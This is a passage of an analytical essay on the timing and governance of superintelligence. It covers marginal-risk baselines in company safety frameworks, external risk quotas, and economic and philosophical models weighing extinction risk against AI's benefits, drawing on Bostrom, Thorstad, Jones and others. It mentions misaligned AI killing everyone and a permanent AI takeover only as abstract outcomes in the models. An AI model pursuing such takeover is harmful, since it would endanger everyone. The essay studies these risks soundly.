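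Marginal risk can also count in a company's favour. A well-protected model that draws customers away from a dangerous one may reduce the total risk, which would make its marginal risk negative. A rule based only on how dangerous the new model is would not account for this reduction.

### A baseline that keeps rising

The main objection is that each release changes the baseline for the next one, so a series of small increases in risk, each reasonable by itself, can add up to a large one.

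Suppose there is a 1% yearly risk of some catastrophe, and a rule allows any release that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. If every release uses its full allowance, the risk after n releases is 1% × 1.1^n:

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 2nd | 1.10% | 1.21% | 0.11 points | 0.21 points |
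| 5th | 1.46% | 1.61% | 0.15 points | 0.61 points |
| 10th | 2.36% | 2.59% | 0.24 points | 1.59 points |
| 18th | 5.05% | 5.56% | 0.51 points | 4.56 points |

If releases came as often as new models have taken the lead on Epoch AI's index, eighteen of them would take little more than three years. Each company would have obeyed the rule and raised the risk by only a tenth, but the risk would be more than five times what it was at the start. The allowance also grows with the risk, so the eighteenth release can add five times as much risk as the first.

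Companies could get the same result without meaning to use any allowance. If their tests can't detect a 10% rise in risk, each new model will appear about as safe as the last, and nobody will notice the trend until someone compares the newest model with a much older one.

The problem gets worse if companies count rival systems that don't exist yet. In the three-developer example, the first to release its system adds all the risk, so it should face the strictest limits under a rule based on marginal risk. But if it can argue that the others will release theirs within weeks, its marginal risk also falls almost to zero. Each developer's baseline then includes the other two, and the rule attributes almost no risk to any of them, even though together they create all of it.

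### How to stop the baseline from hiding the total

One remedy is to compare every model with the same starting point, as parts of the current frameworks already do. When Meta decides which catastrophes its framework should cover, it asks whether people could already bring them about "without access to general-purpose AI". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team with the model could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. As an example of the starting point, it gives a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". Later models, including those from competitors, don't make either test easier to pass.

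In the sequence above, a rule that the risk must never exceed twice the original 1% would allow seven releases and forbid the eighth. But if companies not bound by the rule had already raised the risk to 5%, the rule would forbid every new model, including one that would reduce the risk to 4% by replacing something more dangerous. A fixed baseline is a good way to measure how much the risk has grown, but it can lead to bad decisions about the next release.

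A fixed baseline also gets harder to use over time. Researchers can ask a group of volunteers to work without AI, but they can't easily recreate how people worked in 2023 or make the volunteers forget what they have since learned from AI.

A company could publish both numbers instead of relying on one. Late in the sequence, it might report that the chance of the catastrophe this year is 5.56%, that its newest model accounts for 0.51 points of that, and that the chance would be 1% if nobody had released any of these models. The company can use the second figure to help decide what to do, and the public can use the other two to see how dangerous the situation is and how much companies could achieve by acting together.

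Anthropic has gone some way towards this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the risk from everyone's models. If the risk across the industry is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
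- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's chief executive, its board and its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must all approve the report.

These extra steps make sense because people are good at persuading themselves that what they want to do makes no difference. Glover considered whether it might therefore be better if most people didn't believe the argument, even when it was true. Requiring more people to approve its use is a more honest precaution than keeping the argument secret. But all the required approvers belong to the company's own system of governance, and the policy doesn't always require an outside review. A company can also describe a terrible risk accurately and still add to it.

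Binding agreements go further because they change what each developer can achieve. In the three-developer example, A's withdrawal does nothing while B and C carry on, but once B and C have stopped, A's decision determines whether the disaster happens. Under an agreement that takes effect only if all three sign, a single refusal would be enough to let the disaster happen, so none of them can say that its signature makes no difference.

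Developers can't reliably achieve this by each promising to be careful if everyone else is. If all three developers made that promise, they might all wait for the others to go first. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

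An overseer of this kind could set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the companies, as governments do with fishing quotas, and it might use Shapley values to decide the shares. But nobody can yet measure the risk of a catastrophe to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so the overseer would probably have to regulate things it could check, such as how well a company protects its models from thieves or how often its safeguards fail in tests.

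## Would humanity be safer if advanced AI were never built?

An overseer that set a low enough limit on the risk from AI would in effect stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Humanity would then avoid transition risk, the one-off risk of moving to a world with superintelligence, but would still face background risk, the yearly risk from other hazards such as nuclear war and pandemics. If superintelligence could end those hazards, a world without it might be more dangerous in the long run. Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

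### The dangers that would remain

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of the catastrophes that could threaten civilisation over the next 30 years, and RAND carried it out. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, conclude that the overall risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the coming decade. Apart from AI, they examined five hazards:

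| Hazard | Worst effects | Likelihood | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, possibly extinction | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | Mass illness and death, social disruption | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little evidence about engineered ones | Rising |
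| Climate change | Death, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Supervolcano | Damage to ecosystems and societies | About once every 15,000 years | Steady or falling |
| Large asteroid or comet | Global devastation, possibly extinction | About once every 10 million years | Steady or falling |

This table can't be used to calculate a yearly risk of extinction, because most of these disasters would leave survivors and estimates for nuclear war vary widely. Any single figure has to rely on judgement. In *The precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with AI responsible for about ten percentage points. That leaves about 7% for everything else, or 0.07% a year. About half of this comes from engineered pandemics and hardly any from natural causes. The yearly risk of extinction from natural causes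 is probably below 1 in 87,000.

The LEAP experts seem less worried. Their median answers imply roughly a 5% chance that something other than AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is also about 0.07% a year, but for a much smaller catastrophe than extinction, so the risk of extinction could easily be ten times lower.

AI already affects some of these hazards. Willis and colleagues think it amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, though they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to show by how much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 people, describes how AI might amplify risk. It treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. AI could help an attacker design a pathogen, add weak points to the systems that defend against one, and leave officials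 less time to respond. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the risk would rise by about 73% (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

AI can also help defenders, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do. But the way AI amplifies other hazards complicates the case for stopping its development. A halt today would leave the world with existing AI and whatever it adds to those hazards, but without the superintelligence that might remove them.

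### A way out of the nuclear age

Some people who favour building superintelligence argue from the risk of nuclear war. If the yearly chance of nuclear war stays at 0.5%, the chance of one within a century is about 39%, and over a long enough time one is almost certain. Other crises add to the risk, because a financial collapse or a dispute over water can start a war that turns nuclear. They conclude that humanity needs a way to escape this risk, which could come from social progress or technology.

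One argument for building advanced AI is that human institutions make mistakes too often to be trusted with nuclear weapons indefinitely. For a while, social progress seemed to be reducing the danger of war. Modern economies depend on skills more than land, so conquest is less profitable than it used to be. Between 1991 and the mid-2010s, trade grew and the elites of different countries formed more ties with one another. Then Russia and China moved back towards one-man rule, Russia invaded Ukraine, and North Korea built up its arsenal. According to this argument, a superintelligence could govern better and would have no national interests of its own, and countries that followed its advice would do so well that others would copy them.

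This argument is weakest in assuming that rival governments would accept such an adviser. Somebody has to build it, and a nuclear power that saw its rival about to gain a superintelligence might attack first. People also have other ways to reduce these dangers. Willis and colleagues list smaller arsenals, lower international tensions, vaccines, stockpiles of food and attempts to deflect asteroids. Supervolcanoes are the only one of these dangers that they know of no credible way to prevent.

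Anyone making this argument also has to show that haste is worth the risk. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the extinction risk of the AI transition from 10% to 9%. Suppose also that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, and that one such war in a hundred would cause extinction. The delay then adds about a 5% chance of nuclear war but only a 0.05% chance of extinction from it. The delay is clearly better for the survival of the species, since it removes twenty times as much extinction risk as it adds. But if a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, and an aligned AI would have prevented it, the delay would lead to the deaths of about 2.4% of people in expectation and save only 1%. Someone who cares about the number of deaths could therefore reasonably want to hurry when someone who cares only about extinction would wait.

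### How long to wait

A simple model can balance background risk against transition risk. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, b. At any time t it can build a superintelligence, which has a probability A(t) of being aligned. An aligned system ends all other dangers for good, and an unaligned one kills everyone. Humanity succeeds if it survives until it builds the system and the system is aligned:

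P(success) = e^(−bt) × A(t)

To find out whether waiting helps, we differentiate this with respect to time:

e^(−bt) × (A′ − bA)

Here A′ is the rate at which A is rising. The result is positive, and waiting helps, as long as:

A′/A > b

For example, if the chance of alignment is 80% and rising by one percentage point a year, A′/A is 1.25%. Humanity should then wait unless its background risk is above 1.25% a year.

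Now suppose the transition risk, R = 1 − A, falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year. Then A′ is 0.1R, and the best time to build is when 0.1R = b(1 − R). Solving for R gives the greatest transition risk that humanity should accept:

R = b / (b + 0.1)

If R starts at 20%, the model gives these results:

| Yearly background risk | Greatest acceptable transition risk | Best wait | Chance of success |
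|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% |

Building at once would give an 80% chance of success in all three rows, so under the model a long delay is better unless background risk is very high. But waiting forever is never the best choice under the model. A constant background risk eventually makes extinction certain, so even a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone would be better than none.

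That conclusion depends on caring about the very distant future. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and no superintelligence, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving the next century. For someone concerned with just that century, building a superintelligence now is better than never building one only if the transition risk is below 9.5%.

### A government that fears for itself

A government may be in more danger than humanity. A nuclear war that destroyed one country would probably leave people alive elsewhere, so a government with hostile neighbours might put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year when humanity's risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. By the formula, that government would build a superintelligence once the transition risk fell to about 9%, whereas humanity should wait until it fell to 1%.

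The difference puts everyone else at greater risk. If the transition risk starts at 20%, the government builds advanced AI after 8 years, and humanity's chance of success is about 90%. Waiting 30 years would have raised that chance to 96%.

Progress in safety can even backfire. Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and researchers expect to cut it to 1% in three years. The frightened government would wait, because it would face only about a 3% risk of destruction in the meantime and would gain nine percentage points of safety. Humanity's chance of success would be 98.7%. Now suppose a new technique cuts the transition risk to 3.5% immediately, without improving the result expected in three years. Waiting would now gain the government only 2.5 points, less than the roughly 3% risk of being destroyed first, so it would build immediately and humanity's chance of success would fall to 96.5%.

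The example shows that a government's willingness to wait matters as well as the state of the research. It doesn't justify keeping safety research secret in general, because if the risk were falling steadily and the technique made it fall faster, everyone would benefit.

### Would aligned AI end the other dangers?

The model's most optimistic assumption is that an aligned superintelligence would permanently remove all other risks. *Time of perils*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some reasons to hope so. Aligned AI could block attacks by misaligned AI and enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and people living in space could survive a disaster on Earth.

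Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes ways this hope could fail. Aligned AI might make people richer without making them much safer, or it might advance dangerous fields such as bioengineering faster than anyone could manage the risks. Humanity might also survive the present dangers and face a different one later.

We can adjust the model to allow for this. Suppose aligned AI reduces the yearly risk from b to c instead of to zero, and the aim is to maximise the expected number of years that humanity survives. If the transition risk again falls by 10% a year, the greatest acceptable transition risk becomes:

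R = (b − c) / (b + 0.1)

The case for accepting any transition risk depends on how much the AI would reduce other risks. With b at 0.1%, an AI that halved the background risk would justify a transition risk of about 0.5%, while one that cut it by a tenth would justify only 0.1%. If the AI left other dangers as they were, or made them worse, humanity's best choice would be never to build it. Showing that AI will help with pandemics is not enough, because the same AI may also help people cause them.

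Humanity might also have to make the transition more than once. After a success, a war or pandemic could destroy industrial civilisation, and the survivors' descendants would have to invent AI again. If each transition has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each success has a 10% chance of a later collapse that forces a repeat, the total risk rises from 10% to about 11%. The descendants might not inherit much knowledge from the first transition. Some solid-state drives lose data after a few years without power, and few people know how to align an AI, most of whom would probably die in a collapse that killed nearly everyone.

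### Does safety improve with time?

Waiting helps only if the transition risk falls, and how fast it falls matters a great deal. If it fell by 1% a year instead of 10%, the greatest acceptable risk would be b/(b + 0.01), or about 9% when b is 0.1%. The model thus implies accepting more risk when safety research is going badly, because waiting achieves less. If research had stopped altogether, the model would imply building at once, which seems perverse because restarting the research might be better.

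Delay could also make the transition more dangerous. The most careful developers might lose their lead, or researchers might be unable to test their methods without more advanced systems. On the other hand, governments would lower b if they used the time to reduce their nuclear arsenals and prepare for pandemics, which would make waiting even less risky.

The model also treats the decision as one humanity makes collectively. In practice, a single impatient developer can end the wait for everyone, as the frightened government does.

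### The time of perils

The hope that a superintelligence could make the future safe is one version of an older idea. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period.

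In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this hypothesis. He begins with a model, which he credits to Ord, where the danger never passes. Each century of human life has value v, and each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

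Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does not change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore:

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r has cancelled out. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century of human life. Halving the larger risk is ten times as likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is only a tenth as valuable, because the same high risk returns in every later century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than v.

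People who think existential risk is very high often conclude that reducing it is astronomically important. Thorstad argues that high risk doesn't support that conclusion in a model where every century has equal value, and that it weakens the case in several other models. If the value of each century grows linearly, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50 times the value of this century when the risk per century is 0.2%, but only half the value of this century when the risk is 20%. If every century has equal value and the risk is 20%, even cutting the risk by 10% in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

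A time of perils changes the answer because surviving the present then leads to a long and safe future. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and a safe future is worth S, cutting this century's risk by f is worth:

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part is the extra value during the dangerous centuries, and it is always less than v. The second part can be enormous, since S is 999v if the later risk is 0.1% a century. But it shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity has to survive all the remaining dangerous centuries before it reaches safety. With r at 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth:

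| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The same reasoning applies to building a superintelligence. Suppose the future carries a 20% risk every century, so it is worth 4v, and building a superintelligence carries a transition risk of 20%. Building it raises the value of the future to about 800v if success would cut the later risk to 0.1% a century, but lowers it to 3.2v if the later risk would stay at 20%. Whether building it is worth the risk therefore depends almost entirely on whether the AI would bring lasting safety.

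### Why would the danger pass?

Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented such destructive technologies, and future technologies will probably be even more powerful. So anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why it would.

Sagan and Ord hope that greater wisdom will reduce the risk, and Ord includes virtues such as patience and unity in that wisdom. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large drop in risk. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government that acted for everyone would protect at most twenty times as many people as one of those countries does now. That could make it take existential risk up to twenty times as seriously, but the hypothesis needs a much larger change.

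He sets AI aside in a footnote because the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper, so his challenge doesn't refute the argument that superintelligence could end the time of perils. If anything, it makes that argument more important by weakening the other explanations for why the danger would pass. But many of the same pessimists regard AI as the largest existential risk, even though it may also be their best hope of lasting safety.

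*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a version of the argument that Thorstad posted in 2022, drew several objections. One commenter finds it strange to assume a constant risk, because a larger population should be harder to wipe out and a richer one should spend more on staying alive. Engineers also routinely make machines thousands of times more reliable. But the commenter admits that a larger population would be more dangerous if a single person could destroy everyone.

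Thorstad replies that for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely, the risk generally has to keep falling fast enough that its total over all future time is finite. He accepts that this could happen but wants a model that explains why it would.

Another commenter argues that humanity's long survival makes it unlikely that the risk was always high, so if it is high now, it must have risen. It could then stay high or fall again, and the commenter sees no reason to think a fall much less likely. Many dangers in a person's life pass, such as an infection or a gunshot that misses. Someone replies that the risk could also swing up and down or keep climbing. The same reply makes what may be the best point, that the danger comes from technology, so it's hard to judge how long it will last without looking closely at the technology, and at AI in particular.

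### Can growth make people safer?

Economists have a different reason to expect the risk to fall. In some countries, pollution rose with industrialisation and fell once people were rich enough to care more about clean air than extra goods, a pattern known as an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that existential risk could follow a similar curve.

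One argument is based on how long humanity spends at each level of technology. Suppose it must pass through a stage with a yearly risk of 0.2% before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is about 90%. If faster progress shortens it to 25 years, the chance is about 95%. Stopping at that stage would eventually be fatal, because the risk would never go away. Going backwards wouldn't help much either. If a disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

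Greater wealth could also make people more willing to pay for safety. In one of their models, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. The yearly risk is proportional to:

A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Both α and β are constants, and β is larger. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology becomes a hundred times more productive. If people cut x to about 3% of its old level, the risk falls to a tenth, and they still consume about three times as much as before. Whether the planner will choose this depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If they tire of it fast enough, the risk rises at first, then falls quickly enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely.

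Thorstad criticised an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, in which the risk came from consumption, because engineered pandemics and rogue AI come from new technology. The later version answers that criticism by having technology raise the risk. His doubts about the planner are harder to answer. Safety benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to leave it to others to provide. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the earlier version, makes the related objection that fear of conquest can drive countries to develop dangerous weapons however rich they are.

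More importantly for AI, the argument for speed applies to risks that build up over time, not to transition risks. If building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk whenever it happens, building it sooner doesn't reduce that risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that, without policy, acceleration has no clear effect on transition risk, and that stopping could reduce it by avoiding the dangerous step. They find that a good policy response makes acceleration more likely to help, but they don't show that it always does.

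*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the possibility that the curve peaks so high that reaching the peak sooner would be a mistake, and suggests spending more on safety to lower it instead. The paper's revised version also qualifies the message that "faster is safer". Trammell and Aschenbrenner now say that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, which implies that growth can also be too fast.

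### A model in which people may refuse

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a less favourable conclusion about AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, who fear the same outcome, they expect competition to push people into handing most decisions to transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They also expect the takeover to be permanent. People could then enjoy extraordinary abundance if the AI is aligned, or die, immediately or much later, if it is not.

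They then ask what a benevolent planner would choose on humanity's behalf. The planner would spend a great deal to make extinction less likely. If the risk could not be reduced to zero, the planner would often prefer not to build the AI, unless wealth could keep making life better without limit.

A simplified example shows why that limit matters. Let the value of life today be 1 and the value of extinction be 0. If abundance could make life at most 10% better, building the AI is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below about 9%. If it could make life ten times as good, a chance of up to 90% would be acceptable, and with no upper limit, almost any chance might be acceptable. If people also faced a 10% chance of extinction without the AI, and an aligned AI would remove it, the threshold in the first case would rise from about 9% to about 18%.

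Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the full risk from AI would be higher than the risk they study. They also treat the AI as a single system that dominates all others, which makes the choice starker than it might be in a world with many competing AIs.

Their conclusion is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. A planner could want faster technological progress in general and still refuse a particular technology whose transition risk was too high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. A government could similarly fund defences against nuclear war and pandemics, including some that use narrow AI, while delaying superintelligence.

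## How much should a change in humanity's chances weigh against the benefits of AI?

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about when to build a superintelligence. Suppose both believe that building one today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that the chance would fall to 5% in 20 years, and that a superintelligence that spared us would cure disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 1.2 billion would die during the wait. If the population stays near 8 billion, building now means 800 million expected deaths and waiting means about 1.6 billion, so someone who wants to save as many living people as possible would build now. But waiting halves the chance of extinction, so someone who cares most about whether humanity has a future would wait.

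The person in a hurry holds a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. The patient person holds an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later. The two views have nearly opposite implications, which Bostrom worked out in papers written 23 years apart.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view. He starts with a choice between building a superintelligence immediately and never building one. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years without it. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

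If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit depends on how much longer people would live:

| Life expectancy if it goes well | Highest risk of immediate death that leaves people no worse off on average |
|---|---|
| 45 years | 11% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 80 years | 50% |
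| 200 years | 80% |
| 1,400 years | 97% |

Better lives raise the limit further. If people lived for only 60 years but each year was twice as good, the limit would be 67% instead of 33%.

A gamble can raise average life expectancy even if it would almost certainly kill everyone. With a 97% chance that everyone dies today and a 3% chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years, people would live 42 more years on average, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now. When critics attacked this result, Bostrom replied that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and that he doesn't claim a 97% risk is acceptable.

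### When to build it

Most people would rather wait for a safer system than choose between now and never. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to build is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of death before superintelligence (2.5%, or 1 in 40), m₁ is the chance afterwards (0.07%), and r is the rate at which the AI risk falls. This is the same formula that balanced humanity's background risk against transition risk, but with a person's chance of dying in place of humanity's. The formula gives these waits:

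| Risk if built today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

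The best wait for existing people is eight months, while the best wait for humanity's own interest is 30 years at a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year. The waits differ because each person is 25 times as likely to die in a given year as humanity is to go extinct.

The model probably overstates the urgency, however. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay would do them little harm. Putting 0.8% into the formula lengthens the wait from eight months to roughly ten years.

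Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by allowing for people who care less about benefits the further off they are. If someone discounts the future by 3% a year, centuries of extra life are worth much less to them, and the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the same person should build at once. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting favours speed, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life.

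People may also value their next ten years more than an extra ten years a millennium from now. Bostrom points out that few of us would bet on a coin toss that would either double our remaining lifespan or kill us immediately. Allowing for this makes the model's results more cautious, but a very long delay is still seldom best.

Bostrom bases his practical suggestion on a version in which safety research speeds up once a capable system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. In his scenarios, the risk at first falls by 70% a year. A three-month pause would then cut a 20% risk to about 15%, which far outweighs the ordinary deaths in those three months. The easy improvements soon run out, so the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, speeding up the earlier research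 is also worthwhile, because it brings this period sooner.

A fixed release date is also worse than one that changes with the evidence. If researchers can test the system, they should release it sooner when it keeps passing and later when it keeps failing, provided that whoever is in charge will obey the results.

The best date to build AI differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with five years left to live gains from building once the risk is below about 65%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and sick, would favour an earlier date.

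He leaves the impersonal view to later work and sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, because nobody controls the date and a clumsy pause could backfire. For example, a pause might push research into military programmes or less careful countries, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when it resumes.

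### Longer lives or more money?

Even people who count the same lives can disagree about what those lives would gain from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a planner who must decide when to switch off AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

Suppose consumption grows by a rate g each year while the AI runs, and the yearly risk is d. After T years, the planner's expected value is:

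e^(−dT) × u(e^(gT))

Here u is the value of living at a given level of consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. As people get richer, each extra dollar adds less to their lives, and they would lose more by dying. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth g/d times what a person consumes in a year.

To see how this works, let g be 10% and d be 1%, and suppose a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. The planner should then stop when it is worth ten times as much. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls:

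| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years to run the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

All three planners agree about the growth and the danger. One accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction and another only 1 in 40, purely because they disagree about how much good it does to make rich people richer. Economists have not agreed on a value for this, and they would be applying it to levels of wealth that nobody has experienced.

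Jones finds that the planner will tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra money matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. By Bostrom's simple rule, doubling people's remaining life expectancy would justify a 50% risk even if nobody got richer. So the case for accepting a high risk on behalf of existing people depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

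### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view. He argued that a civilisation spread across our part of the universe could support so many people that each second of delay loses the potential for more than 100 trillion lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of a future that could last for billions of years, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

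Ten million years is 1% of a billion, so if the opportunity lasts at least a billion years, losing the first 10 million is no worse than a 1% chance of losing all of it.

In the simple 2026 model, by contrast, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% is worth a delay of about five months. On the other view, the same reduction is worth a delay over 20 million times as long. Realistic disagreements about the probabilities make far less difference.

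The impersonal view can also lead to alarming conclusions. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls Bostrom's later claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This follows if the future could contain 10^16 people, since a one in 100 million chance of saving them would save 100 million on average. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking that claim literally. A government that acted on it might sacrifice a great many living people for an immeasurably small reduction in risk.

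Huge estimates of this kind also depend on humanity lasting a long time, and Thorstad's model shows that a high risk in every later century would make its future short. Many people also doubt that creating a new happy person is as important as saving an existing one.

Few of us hold either view in its pure form, and giving even modest weight to future generations can change the answer considerably. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In Bostrom's model, the best time to build is then in about nine years, when the risk is still 32% and people would gain an average of 774 more years. One reader suggested testing the model by supposing people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. They would then wait about 22 years, the risk would fall to 16%, and they could still expect to live for nearly 700 more years.

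### What the critics say

Häggström has learned a lot from Bostrom but finds the 2026 paper abhorrent. He points out that it considers people's well-being but not most of their preferences. He thinks ordinary people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

Other critics who discussed the paper with Bostrom online similarly argued that people want humanity to continue after they are gone and want good lives for children who don't exist yet. One critic compared an analysis that ignores these wishes to advice for someone who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive.

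Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and as worth working out separately. He agreed that existing people may want the world not to end, and said this belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk. His paper allows for love between people alive today, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because the young want their parents saved quickly and the old want their grandchildren kept safe.

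He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. His critics answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and even longer for nuclear waste. This disagreement is only partly relevant, because someone can care much less about future people than about living ones and still be horrified by extinction.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that people who were simply asked did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most of humanity. Many more did so after the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. People do seem to care about the future, but how much depends on whether something has prompted them to think about it.

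Another reader offered a thought experiment to show that the simple model ignores whether humanity survives. The reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of a random 97% of people. Survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Life expectancy is identical, so the model treats the two as equally good. Most of us would be appalled by the second, yet it would leave 240 million people who could rebuild, while the first would probably leave nobody. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to give the end of humanity no weight beyond the deaths involved.

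Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's people. The omission matters especially because Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, and a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation the surgeon thinks would lengthen the patient's life.

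Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that patients make the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that his models can inform a decision whoever makes it. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a company is entitled to act on the result. A majority vote wouldn't entirely solve the problem either, since the people who voted against would face the same danger.

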